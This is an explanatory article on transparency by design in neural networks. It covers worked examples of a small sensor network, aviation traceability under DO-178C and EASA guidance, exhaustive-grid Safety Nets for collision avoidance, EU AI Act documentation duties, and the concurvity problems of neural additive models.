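# Transparency by Design in Neural Networks: What Can Be Traced to Intended Behaviour

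## What designers choose and what training decides

Transparency by design means building a neural network so that some of the parts that compute its output are readable. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through many small arithmetic units, and a long list of adjustable values, called parameters, determines its output. Engineers choose the data, the layout and the score that the network should improve, but an automatic procedure called training sets the parameters. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and some models have trillions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

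When a conventional program refuses a loan, an engineer can usually follow the refusal back to a line of code that somebody wrote for a reason. This is harder with a neural network because nobody wrote its parameters. A trace is a documented link from a requirement or design decision to a part of the network, its data or its training, with the evidence for that link. To establish one, an engineer has to show that the part does what the designers wanted. This requires a statement of the intended behaviour, written before anyone checks, that says what the designers meant the system, or one named part of it, to do.

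### A network small enough to check by hand

A valve might have two sensors, each reporting 1 for "open" and 0 for "closed". A network that flags disagreement between them should output 1 for the readings [0, 1] and [1, 0], and 0 for [0, 0] and [1, 1]. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it. Two layers of units can, and an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2024) gives a solution with every number filled in.

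The building block is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the results along with a constant, the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs. The middle layer of the valve network has two units:

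h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output layer has one:

y = ReLU(1·h₁ − 2·h₂)

With one sensor open, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0, and the flag y is 1. With both open, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 2 − 2 = 0.

The textbook simply gives those weights. In practice, training has to find them, and this requires a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer, such as the squared error (y − correct answer)². The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over the examples many times.

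Suppose the middle layer is fixed and training adjusts only the two output weights, u₁ and u₂, which start at the arbitrary values 0.5 and 0.1. The first example is [0, 1], with correct answer 1. The middle layer gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so y is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The gradient for u₁ is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × h₁ = −1, and for u₂ it is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × h₂ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, u₁ rises to 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. With more steps on this example, u₁ approaches 1, while u₂ stays at 0.1 because its gradient is a multiple of h₂, which is 0.

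Now suppose the engineers trained on old logs in which the two sensors never read "open" at the same moment. Then h₂ is zero on every example, so u₂ stays at 0.1. The loss, which is the only score anyone is watching, still reaches zero. The first time both sensors read "open" together, the output is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1.

| Sensors | Correct flag | h₁ | h₂ | Flag, textbook weights (1, −2) | Flag, trained on the old logs (1, 0.1) |
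|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 |

The network raises its strongest flag when the sensors agree. Nobody chose the 0.1 that contributes to it, and no example tested it. If the engineers add cases with both sensors open, the gradient for u₂ is no longer zero, and training lowers that weight towards −2.

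### Where the requirement gets in

Ren's university lecture slides, *Feedforward Neural Network & RNN* (2026), list the ingredients of supervised learning as data, a model, a loss and an optimisation algorithm. People supply all four. They collect and label the examples, choose the architecture (how many units there are and which connect to which), write the loss, and pick settings such as the step size and the starting weights. The optimisation algorithm then produces the final weights. The requirement itself is not one of the four ingredients, so "flag disagreement" can affect the weights only through one or more of them. In the valve example, the gap was in the data.

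Different sets of weights can produce the same correct behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin point out that infinitely many sets of weights compute even a function as simple as "and". Two training runs can therefore meet the same requirement with parts that do different jobs, so an account of one network may not apply to the other.

Designers can write an architecture that guarantees a property whatever the weights turn out to be. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, has a good example, though explaining it requires a few more terms.

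A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, a vector. That vector starts off a running total, the residual stream, of which there is one for each position in the text. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. Some components are small feedforward networks much like the one for the valve. The others are attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) set it out, a head uses three weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector at each position. To update position i, it scores each position j by the product of i's query and j's key:

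score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors in those shares, and a fourth matrix converts the sum into something it can add to the stream. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a head working at the word "it" might give large shares to "chicken" and "road".

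The network's last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score, called an output logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. For example, if the six logits are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, the token with logit 3.2 gets a probability of 0.74.

A model that predicts the next token must not use the tokens that come after it, so designers set the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into an attention share of exactly zero. This guarantees that no later token can influence an earlier prediction, whatever the model's weights are. An engineer can trace that guarantee to a design decision by reading the code. The code does not show whether a head gives its largest share to "chicken" or to "road", because that depends on the query and key matrices, whose values are learned in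 training.

### Three claims about a part

People who call part of a network "interpretable" can mean three different things. The arithmetic claim is that a person can follow which numbers go in, what happens to them, and what comes out. The meaning claim is that the part represents what its label says. The intent claim is that the part does what its designers intended. It helps to distinguish these claims because evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

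For the valve network that the engineers trained on old logs, the arithmetic claim holds, but the claims about meaning and intent do not. Suppose the designers meant h₁ to detect disagreement between the two sensors. An engineer checks h₁ against the logs, finds that it is 0 whenever both sensors are closed and 1 whenever exactly one is open, and labels it "sensors disagree". The arithmetic claim is true because h₁ is the sum of the two readings. The meaning claim is false because h₁ is 2 when both sensors are open, so it counts open readings. The label fitted the logs only because they left out that case. The intent claim is also false, because the unit meant to signal disagreement drives the flag to 2.1 when both sensors are open and therefore agree.

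The textbook version of the network contains the same h₁, with the same wrong label, and gets all four cases right because h₂ subtracts the excess. So correct outputs don't guarantee that the parts are labelled correctly. Even when a label is correct, the designers may not have intended the network to use what it describes. For example, a unit in a lending network might track the applicant's age perfectly, and so be correctly labelled "age", even though the designers meant age to play no role.

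In larger systems too, the arithmetic alone does not show what the values mean. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) compares two ways of turning a network's internal vector into a list of concepts. One is a sparse encoder, in which few concepts are active at a time and researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for. The other is a concept bottleneck, in which people label the training examples with the concepts and the loss penalises wrong concept values. Both use the same tensor operation, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies an activation function. They differ in the loss and in what the concepts mean, neither of which appears in the formula.

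The arithmetic of a transformer can be just as readable and just as uninformative. In a model with attention heads and no feedforward layers, according to *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), the residual stream is strictly a sum of the initial embeddings and the heads' outputs. With a single layer, each logit then splits exactly into one contribution per head plus the contribution of the embeddings. An engineer could report that one head added 2.0 to the logit for "fish" and be perfectly right. Why the head did so, and whether anyone wanted it to, would still be open. (Standard transformers complicate even the bookkeeping, with feedforward layers and a step that rescales the whole stream before the unembedding.)

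### Explaining afterwards and building it in

One of the two broad ways to get a readable account of a network is post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method that played no part in training. LIME and SHAP, two widely used examples, alter the input and use the changes in output to estimate how much each feature mattered. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it.

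Transparency by design puts the readable part inside the computation. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey from the ACL conference on language technology, use causal necessity as the test. The interpretable components must lie on the path that computes the output, so that modifying them changes the output directly. h₂ in the textbook valve network passes this test, because fixing it at zero while both sensors are open changes the flag from 0 to 2. A probe that reads h₁ and prints "sensors disagree" fails, because deleting it never changes the flag.

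This test is right but weak. Even in an opaque network, any unit with a working connection to the output lies on the path, so the test depends almost entirely on the word "interpretable". A mislabelled unit passes as easily as a correctly labelled one. The test also does not require the whole path to be readable. Gao and colleagues count hybrid designs as transparent by design, although these compute the output from both named concepts and an unlabelled vector that passes through a side channel. They describe this as giving up some of the match between explanation and computation for better performance. According to Barbiero, most interpretable architectures begin with a "backbone" that turns the raw input into an internal vector before any concept appears, so the readable part starts partway along the path.

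Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already objected to taking such designs on trust. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued that inherently interpretable models give more faithful explanations than post hoc methods do. Jacovi and Goldberg answered that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They could point to attention shares, which lie on the path from input to output. Researchers had treated these shares as a built-in explanation of what a model relied on, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

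Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who is considering a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

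But "reasoning process" has no agreed definition for a network, so researchers use indirect measures, whose results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem. A narrower definition is easier to work with. It counts an explanation as faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when the parts it names are changed. "h₂ cancels the flag when both sensors are open" predicts the jump from 0 to 2 in the textbook network, so it is faithful there. In the network from the old logs, fixing h₂ at zero only moves the output from 2.1 to 2.0, so the same sentence is false. Larger networks need more elaborate versions of this check, and faithfulness is usually a matter of degree, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg think people should report it.

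A faithful explanation can also reveal a fault in a network. "The flag roughly counts open sensors" faithfully describes the network trained on the old logs, and it gives an engineer reason to reject that network.

In their survey, Gao and colleagues sort the designs into five overlapping families. Functional transparency builds the calculation from pieces with a plain mathematical form. Concept alignment ties internal units to human concepts, and representational decomposability keeps different factors in separate parts of the internal vectors. Explicit modularization sends each input through a few selected modules. Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise standard network to leave most of its connections or activations unused, though Gao and colleagues caution that a sparse network's features may still lack any stable human meaning.

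## Stating the intent and choosing what to trace it to

Aviation engineers linked software to written intent long before anyone proposed neural networks for the cockpit. Their software standard, DO-178C, requires every piece of code to have a reason and every requirement to be implemented in code. It shows what a complete trace looks like and which link is missing when training sets the weights.

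### How a trace works in ordinary software

Engineers start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, refine them into low-level requirements, and then write the code. DO-178C defines low-level requirements as "software requirements from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". Engineers choose the components as they refine the requirements, because a component can't have its own requirement until someone has decided to include it.

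*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a trace as typically a comment above a function, giving the number of the requirement that the function serves. The comment proves nothing about the function, but whoever writes it has to think of a justification. If an engineer can't find a requirement for some code, the code may be unnecessary or may do something nobody wanted. Engineers also check from requirements to code, and a requirement with no code is often one that the team forgot.

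Suppose the requirements for a flight computer include a warning when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. The code contains the warning and a routine that silences it after ten seconds. If the tests only check that the warning starts, they all pass. Tracing the code to the requirements would still reveal the silencing routine, because no requirement mentions it.

According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), each requirement under DO-178C must also be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results.

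### Where the chain breaks

The program that runs a neural network is short and generic. A trace from "flag disagreement" to the valve network's code would end at a routine for multiplying and adding, which could also run a pedestrian detector. The weights make the network a valve monitor. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the weights as at least as important as the code, and concludes that engineers cannot tie requirements to particular lines of code.

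Durand and colleagues give three reasons not to trace requirements to the weights. A model may have millions of weights, with different subsets active on different inputs. Training derives them from examples, so any link from a weight to a requirement has to pass through the data. And the intermediate layers often hold values that a reviewer cannot compare with a requirement. They overstate the problem when they call it impossible to trace the effect of a single parameter on the output, since anyone can change a weight and observe the result. The difficulty is in determining which requirement that effect serves.

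The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged at a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the usual flow-down of requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data.

### Could anyone have written the low-level requirements?

Aravantinos and Diehl think the low-level requirements were never available. If engineers could break "find the pedestrians" into subproblems precise enough to program, they would program them. They turn to networks when this fails, as it did in computer vision, where networks outperformed decades of hand-built methods by finding their own decompositions. On this view, the requirements are missing because of the kind of functions people give to networks, so a better network would not supply them.

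There are exceptions. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) saved memory by training networks to reproduce a table that already listed the right collision-avoidance advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. Such a table satisfies the DO-178C definition because a programmer can implement it as it stands. This one case does little to weaken Aravantinos and Diehl's claim, since they said only that functions given to networks "generally" resist decomposition.

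The argument still holds under the strict definition for concept layers, whose units each have a human-readable meaning, although they are a harder test. A designer could split pedestrian detection into units for "head", "legs" and "upright posture", followed by a rule that combines them. This decomposes the task and gives each unit its own requirement. But nobody can write the code for "legs" from its requirement either, so the network still has to learn it in training.

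A requirement can be too vague to program and still precise enough to test. For example, an engineer can compare the output of a "legs" unit with pictures in which people have marked the legs. An undivided network has no agreed place to make that comparison. A designer who divides the network into parts therefore gets a middle level of requirements, each of which needs its own evidence.

Designers can also divide the inputs among several networks without dividing the reasoning. Christensen and colleagues use 40 small networks for advice on turning, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five possible previous advisories. Given a piece of advice, an engineer can name the network that produced it and the design decision that assigned that case to it, but cannot trace the advice further inside the network.

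### Substitutes for the missing level

Aravantinos and Diehl propose to replace the low-level requirements with everything that training software needs to produce the network: the training data, the architecture and the training configuration. The configuration includes the loss, the step size, the random seeds and the versions of software and hardware. This fits the wording of DO-178C well, since the software can build the network from these items "without further information". They also split the source code into the architecture, which people write, and the weights, which training generates. Some links are then easy to keep, such as a record of which version of the data produced which weights, which teams do lose track of.

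The substitution has a drawback. A low-level requirement describes what a piece of code should do, whereas a training configuration describes how to produce the network. A reviewer can read the whole configuration without learning how the finished network will behave.

Tracing data to requirements takes an extra step. Take the requirement "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". If every picture in the dataset shows a city, they all trace to the requirement, but that link doesn't justify including any particular one. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a **domain coverage model**, a breakdown of the situations that the requirement includes, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture links to a situation, and each situation links to the requirement. If too many pictures share a situation, it is too broad to justify any of them, though Aravantinos and Diehl don't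 say how many is too many. If a situation has hardly any pictures, either the data have a gap or the breakdown is too fine. The labels may need the same kind of breakdown, for example to check that the marked pedestrians appear in all parts of the picture.

A model like this would have revealed the fault in the valve network. Its entries would be "both closed", "one open" and "both open", and the old logs contain nothing for the third. But Aravantinos and Diehl only require the finished documents to agree with each other, so engineers may write or revise the model after collecting the data. Engineers who drew up their list of situations from the old logs would also have left out "both open", and the documents would still have agreed.

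Aravantinos and Diehl trace the decisions behind the architecture and the configuration. Engineers mostly arrive at a design by trying something, measuring it and trying again, so the only justification they can give for a version is that it beats the one before. Each version therefore links to the previous one, with a written reason for the change and the value of a metric that stays the same throughout the project. If the metric changes, the team has to recheck the whole chain. Aravantinos and Diehl also considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but rejected the idea because nobody could interpret the role of a particular neuron.

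These **trial-and-error traces** are easy to fake. A developer can submit the last version and pretend it was the first. Requiring every project to start from a catalogue of simple networks would prevent that, but the developer could still hide the versions in between. Limiting each step to, say, one new layer would prevent that too, but it would rule out networks that only start to work after several additions. Aravantinos and Diehl leave this problem unsolved.

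SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer called the tracing of versions together with their metric values excellent, but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. Another complained that the paper neither offered nor evaluated a concrete metric.

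The first reviewer's objection is correct, and its implications are wider than the reviewer recognised. A series of improving scores shows that each network outperformed the previous one, but the final network may still not meet the requirement. Traces in ordinary software don't prove correctness either, but a sceptical reviewer can read the function they point to. Reviewers can't read a network's weights in the same way because they are just a list of numbers, so they have to rely almost entirely on testing.

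### A trace table for pedestrian detection

Suppose a carmaker writes requirement R1: "Detect pedestrians on urban streets, by day and by night." Aravantinos and Diehl suggest that mistaking a car for a pedestrian is tolerable but mistaking a pedestrian for a car is not. The team's metric therefore gives each missed pedestrian the same weight as ten false alarms, and a lower score is better. The entries and figures here are invented.

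| Entry | Linked to | Evidence on file | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A: one-way street, day | R1 | 4,000 training pictures | Whether the network learned people or something that accompanies them |
| Situation B: roundabout, night | R1 | 12 training pictures | Nearly everything about this situation |
| Metric: false alarms + 10 × misses | R1 | Written reason: a miss can kill | Whether 10 is the right factor |
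| Network 1 | Catalogue of simple designs | 120 misses, 300 false alarms, score 1,500 | Whether 1,500 is good enough |
| Network 2: one layer added | Network 1, which missed distant people | 90 misses, 450 false alarms, score 1,350 | Where the 90 misses are |
| Weights of network 2 | Data version 7, design 2, seed 3 | Retraining gives the same weights | What any of them does |

The table shows the shortage at night-time roundabouts before training starts. It also lets a reviewer dispute the factor of ten, which is the only reason the team prefers network 2 even though it makes more mistakes than network 1 (540 against 420).

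Suppose that the test pictures include 20 pedestrians at roundabouts at night, and that network 1 misses 5 of them and network 2 misses 12. The overall score has still improved, so the trace records the change from network 1 to network 2 as justified. Aravantinos and Diehl ask for a single metric, which allows such a change. Gariel and colleagues recommend additional limits on the error rate in specific situations. Both networks would have failed a limit of 5% for every situation in the table.

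No row connects R1 to a weight. Every row can be correct even if network 2 has learned to look for zebra crossings instead of people, provided most of the people in the test pictures are standing on a crossing.

### What EASA asks for

EASA set out its approach, **learning assurance**, in the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Conventional aviation development follows a V, with requirements going down one side, from the aircraft to its parts, and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W, and attaches numbered objectives to each stage.

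Several of these requirements match the substitutes above. The applicant, the company seeking approval, must define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned component has to work. Those conditions must trace to the conditions in which the whole system operates. The applicant must be able to trace every dataset to its sources and repeat every processing step. It must also describe the architecture, explain how the loss relates to the performance metrics, and state what explanations the chosen model can provide.

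One way to check the data, EASA suggests, is to divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the examples in each. Two valve sensors give four boxes, and the old logs leave one empty. But the number of boxes grows quickly. Ten conditions with five ranges each make 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, so a million pictures would leave at least 89% of the boxes empty. EASA says this kind of assessment needs extensive expert judgement in most cases.

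Unlike Aravantinos and Diehl, EASA requires tests as well as traces. The applicant must verify the trained model against its requirements and show that the test cases cover all of them. In principle, this answers the SAFECOMP reviewer. Training also produces what EASA calls "derived requirements", which may not trace to any higher-level requirement. The choice of ReLU might be one. The applicant must validate derived requirements and pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, which puts the gaps in the trace on record.

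Tests only sample the possible inputs, so EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far the error in service can exceed the error in development. One classical bound on this gap is

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. If d and n are both one million and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.83. It promises only that the error rate will rise by less than 83 percentage points. To bring it down to one percentage point would take roughly 120 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without unreasonable amounts of data.

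Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, argue that certification doesn't require understanding a network's inner layers, and that allowing only interpretable models would reduce performance. They would instead give each function a maximum probability of failure, such as one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, and estimate the real probability from tests. This is a serious argument against transparency by design, at least for requirements that concern only how often the output is wrong. But it depends heavily on the tests resembling real operation. The faulty valve network would score perfectly on any number of cases drawn from the old logs. Simple random testing also requires many cases. It takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure to support a rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and about 3 billion to support the rate of one in a billion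 that applies to catastrophic failures. Durand and colleagues therefore choose their simulated test cases with a statistical method that needs fewer of them.

None of this is settled practice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes moving traceably from operating conditions to the networks as a key remaining challenge under EASA's framework. Christensen and colleagues report that machine learning has fitted into conventional aviation processes only for selected applications, and only up to assurance level C, two levels below the level required for functions whose failure would be catastrophic.

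The industry standard, which EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together as ED-324 and ARP6983, is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026. EASA is also revising its own guidance. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

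### Checking every input

If a network has few enough inputs, engineers can test all of them. Christensen and colleagues did this with two simplified, open-source versions of a future collision-avoidance system called ACAS X. One advises pilots to turn and the other to climb or descend. The output of each must match a reference table at every point on a grid of inputs.

Each of the 40 turning networks takes three inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. The grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, or 53,792 points. After training, Christensen and colleagues ran every point through the network and compared its output with the reference table. They stored the points where the network was wrong, with the correct advice, in a small lookup table. In operation, the system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if the input isn't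 there. They call this combination a **Safety Net**, and by construction it gives the correct advice at every grid point.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and lookup tables | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the simplified systems have much smaller grids. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing or descending, both less than the Safety Nets take. The method makes sense when a grid is small enough to check on the ground but too large to store on board.

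The guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point. The grid has neighbouring points at 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so an aircraft 43,000 feet away gets the advice for 40,000. The check does not show that this advice is right for 43,000.

The check also doesn't explain the networks. Christensen and colleagues point out that even their worst network would remain certifiable, because the lookup table compensates for its mistakes. They have shown that the system as a whole does what the reference table specifies. If the table expresses the designers' intent, so does the system, though nobody knows what any unit in the networks represents. Whether the table expresses that intent has to be established separately, because the table is itself the output of an optimisation.

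Every extra input multiplies the number of points. The simplified turning system fixes the speed of both aircraft. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid over the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network, more than 20,000 times as many. The method is impossible for camera images, because even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. There is also no reference table for pedestrians, so people have to label the pictures, and they can label only the ones they have.

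### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires some of this record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. These usually include networks that score people's creditworthiness.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover the system's general logic, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, and any trade-offs the provider made to comply with the Act. It must also cover where the training data came from, how they were selected and labelled, the tests and their metrics, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. Much of this resembles what Aravantinos and Diehl proposed, although the Act doesn't require a link from each version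 to the previous one. Annex IV also mentions "the relevance of the different parameters", but doesn't make clear whether this means learned weights.

Article 13 requires the system's design to be transparent enough for the people who use it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the known risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Neither article requires readable parts inside the network, so a provider could plausibly comply while using an opaque network if it kept good records and wrote clear instructions.

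For aircraft and cars, the Act does not apply Articles 11 and 13 directly but amends the laws for those sectors so that future rules take its high-risk requirements into account. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Providers can confirm the current dates in the consolidated text of the Act.

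## Architectures that split a decision into separate terms

Some requirements limit how a particular input may affect the output. For example, a lender might require that a longer credit history never raises an applicant's estimated risk. This is hard to check in an ordinary network, because the effect of credit history can depend on every other input. Designers can instead build a network whose output is a sum with one term per input, and then check only the term for credit history.

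### One curve per input

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input its own small network and added up the results:

g(expected output) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here β is a baseline and each fₖ is a small network that receives only the input xₖ. The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Training adjusts all the networks together.

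To read the model, an engineer first centres each term by subtracting its average over the training data, and then adjusts the baseline to match. The engineer plots each fₖ as a curve, with shading to show how many training examples lie under each stretch of it. Suppose the lender's network estimates the chance that an applicant will miss payments. The baseline is −1.0, and one applicant's debts contribute 0.8, recent late payments 0.6, and credit history −0.1:

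−1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3

p = 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) ≈ 0.57

With all three terms at zero, the probability would be 0.27. The terms add up in log-odds, so none of them changes the probability by a fixed number of percentage points. The 0.8 for debts raises it by 18 points if added first and by 20 if added last.

The architecture guarantees that the curves make up the whole calculation and that each input's contribution depends on that input alone. If the curve for credit history never rises, the lender's requirement holds for every possible applicant, including those whose combination of inputs nobody has tested.

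The curves can be readable without matching the designers' intent. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, recalls an additive model of pneumonia patients in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more urgently. The model had learned this pattern correctly, but its readable terms let people see that they shouldn't use it to decide who needs care.

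Agarwal and colleagues compared their design with simpler models and with less restricted ones. AUC measures how well a model separates two classes, so higher is better, while RMSE measures the typical error, so lower is better.

| Model | Deaths in intensive care, MIMIC-II (AUC) | Card fraud, Credit (AUC) | House prices, California Housing (RMSE) | Credit scores, FICO (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
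| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

The additive model performs almost as well as the ordinary network on the two classification tasks, but its error on house prices is 14% higher. In Di Cecco's more recent comparison, every additive model beat the ordinary network on three clinical datasets.

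### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose another of the lender's networks sets credit limits. Its training records hold two income figures, one stated by the applicant and one from the tax return, and the two are equal in every record. The lender wants the network to use the tax return figure. If both figures are x, training could produce the terms (x, 0), (0, x) or (2x, −x), where the first term comes from the stated figure and the second from the tax return. Each pair adds up to x, so all three have the same loss.

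| Term for stated income | Term for verified income | Limit if both are 3 | Limit if stated is 5 and verified is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | x | 3 | 2 |
| 2x | −x | 3 | 8 |

Only the network with terms (0, x) does what the lender wants. The one with (2x, −x) counts any exaggeration of income twice and lowers the limit as the income on the tax return rises. Each sum is still exact and correctly predicts how its own network responds when an input changes. But an explanation is identifiable only if the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives, and these records can't do that for any of the three.

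Statisticians call this problem **concurvity**. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of curves g₁, …, g_p, not all zero, that cancel out on the data:

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + g_p(x_p) = 0 for every example

For the lender, the cancelling combination is "stated minus verified". Training can add any multiple of it to the terms without changing any prediction on the records, so infinitely many networks are equivalent on those records.

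The inputs don't even have to be correlated. Siems and colleagues built a dataset in which one input is a random number, as often negative as positive, and the other is its absolute value. Their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve turns the first into a copy of the second. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) argue in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that neural networks make this old problem worse because they can learn almost any curve. The problem is especially bad when one term is a deep network. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a proof that the terms are not identifiable under concurvity. For example, if a model adds a term for a patient's X-ray to a term for age, and the X-ray reveals age, the image term can absorb any share of the age effect.

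Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × average of |correlation(fᵢ, fⱼ)| over all pairs of terms

The designer sets the penalty's weight, λ. On California Housing, networks were trained from 60 random starts with the penalty and 60 without it. Without the penalty, the terms for the number of households and the population were large and mostly cancelled each other out, whereas with it both contributed little. The penalty raised the average error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

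The penalty rules out (2x, −x), whose terms are perfectly correlated, but it doesn't distinguish between (x, 0) and (0, x). When Siems and colleagues made two inputs identical, the penalised network settled on one or the other without favouring either. Zhang and colleagues add that curves with little correlation can still depend on each other non-linearly. In another test, they replaced one of the three inputs that directly affected the outcome with a related input that didn't, and the error rose only slightly, from 0.528 to 0.539.

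They recommend giving experts several equally good models instead of one. This suits a scientist who wants to learn from the curves which inputs matter. The lender's task is easier because it already knows which income it wants to use and can delete the other. If the network needs both, the lender has to find records in which they differ.

### When inputs interact

No additive model can do the valve monitor's job, which is to flag disagreement between two sensors. The model's outputs for [0, 0] and [1, 1] must add up to the same total as its outputs for [0, 1] and [1, 0], because both totals contain the same terms. The correct flags add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Applying a cut-off to the output doesn't help, because with equal totals, both outputs for agreement can't fall below the cut-off while both outputs for disagreement lie above it.

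The old logs lacked the case of two open sensors. An additive model that fits the three logged cases must output 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for the missing one, so the additive restriction guarantees a wrong answer there.

Predicting house prices involves a milder version of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues' longitude curve jumps near San Francisco. Redding, a much cheaper city about 300 km to the north, has almost the same longitude, so it gets the same contribution. The latitude curve has to correct for this, but any correction also applies to every other place at Redding's latitude.

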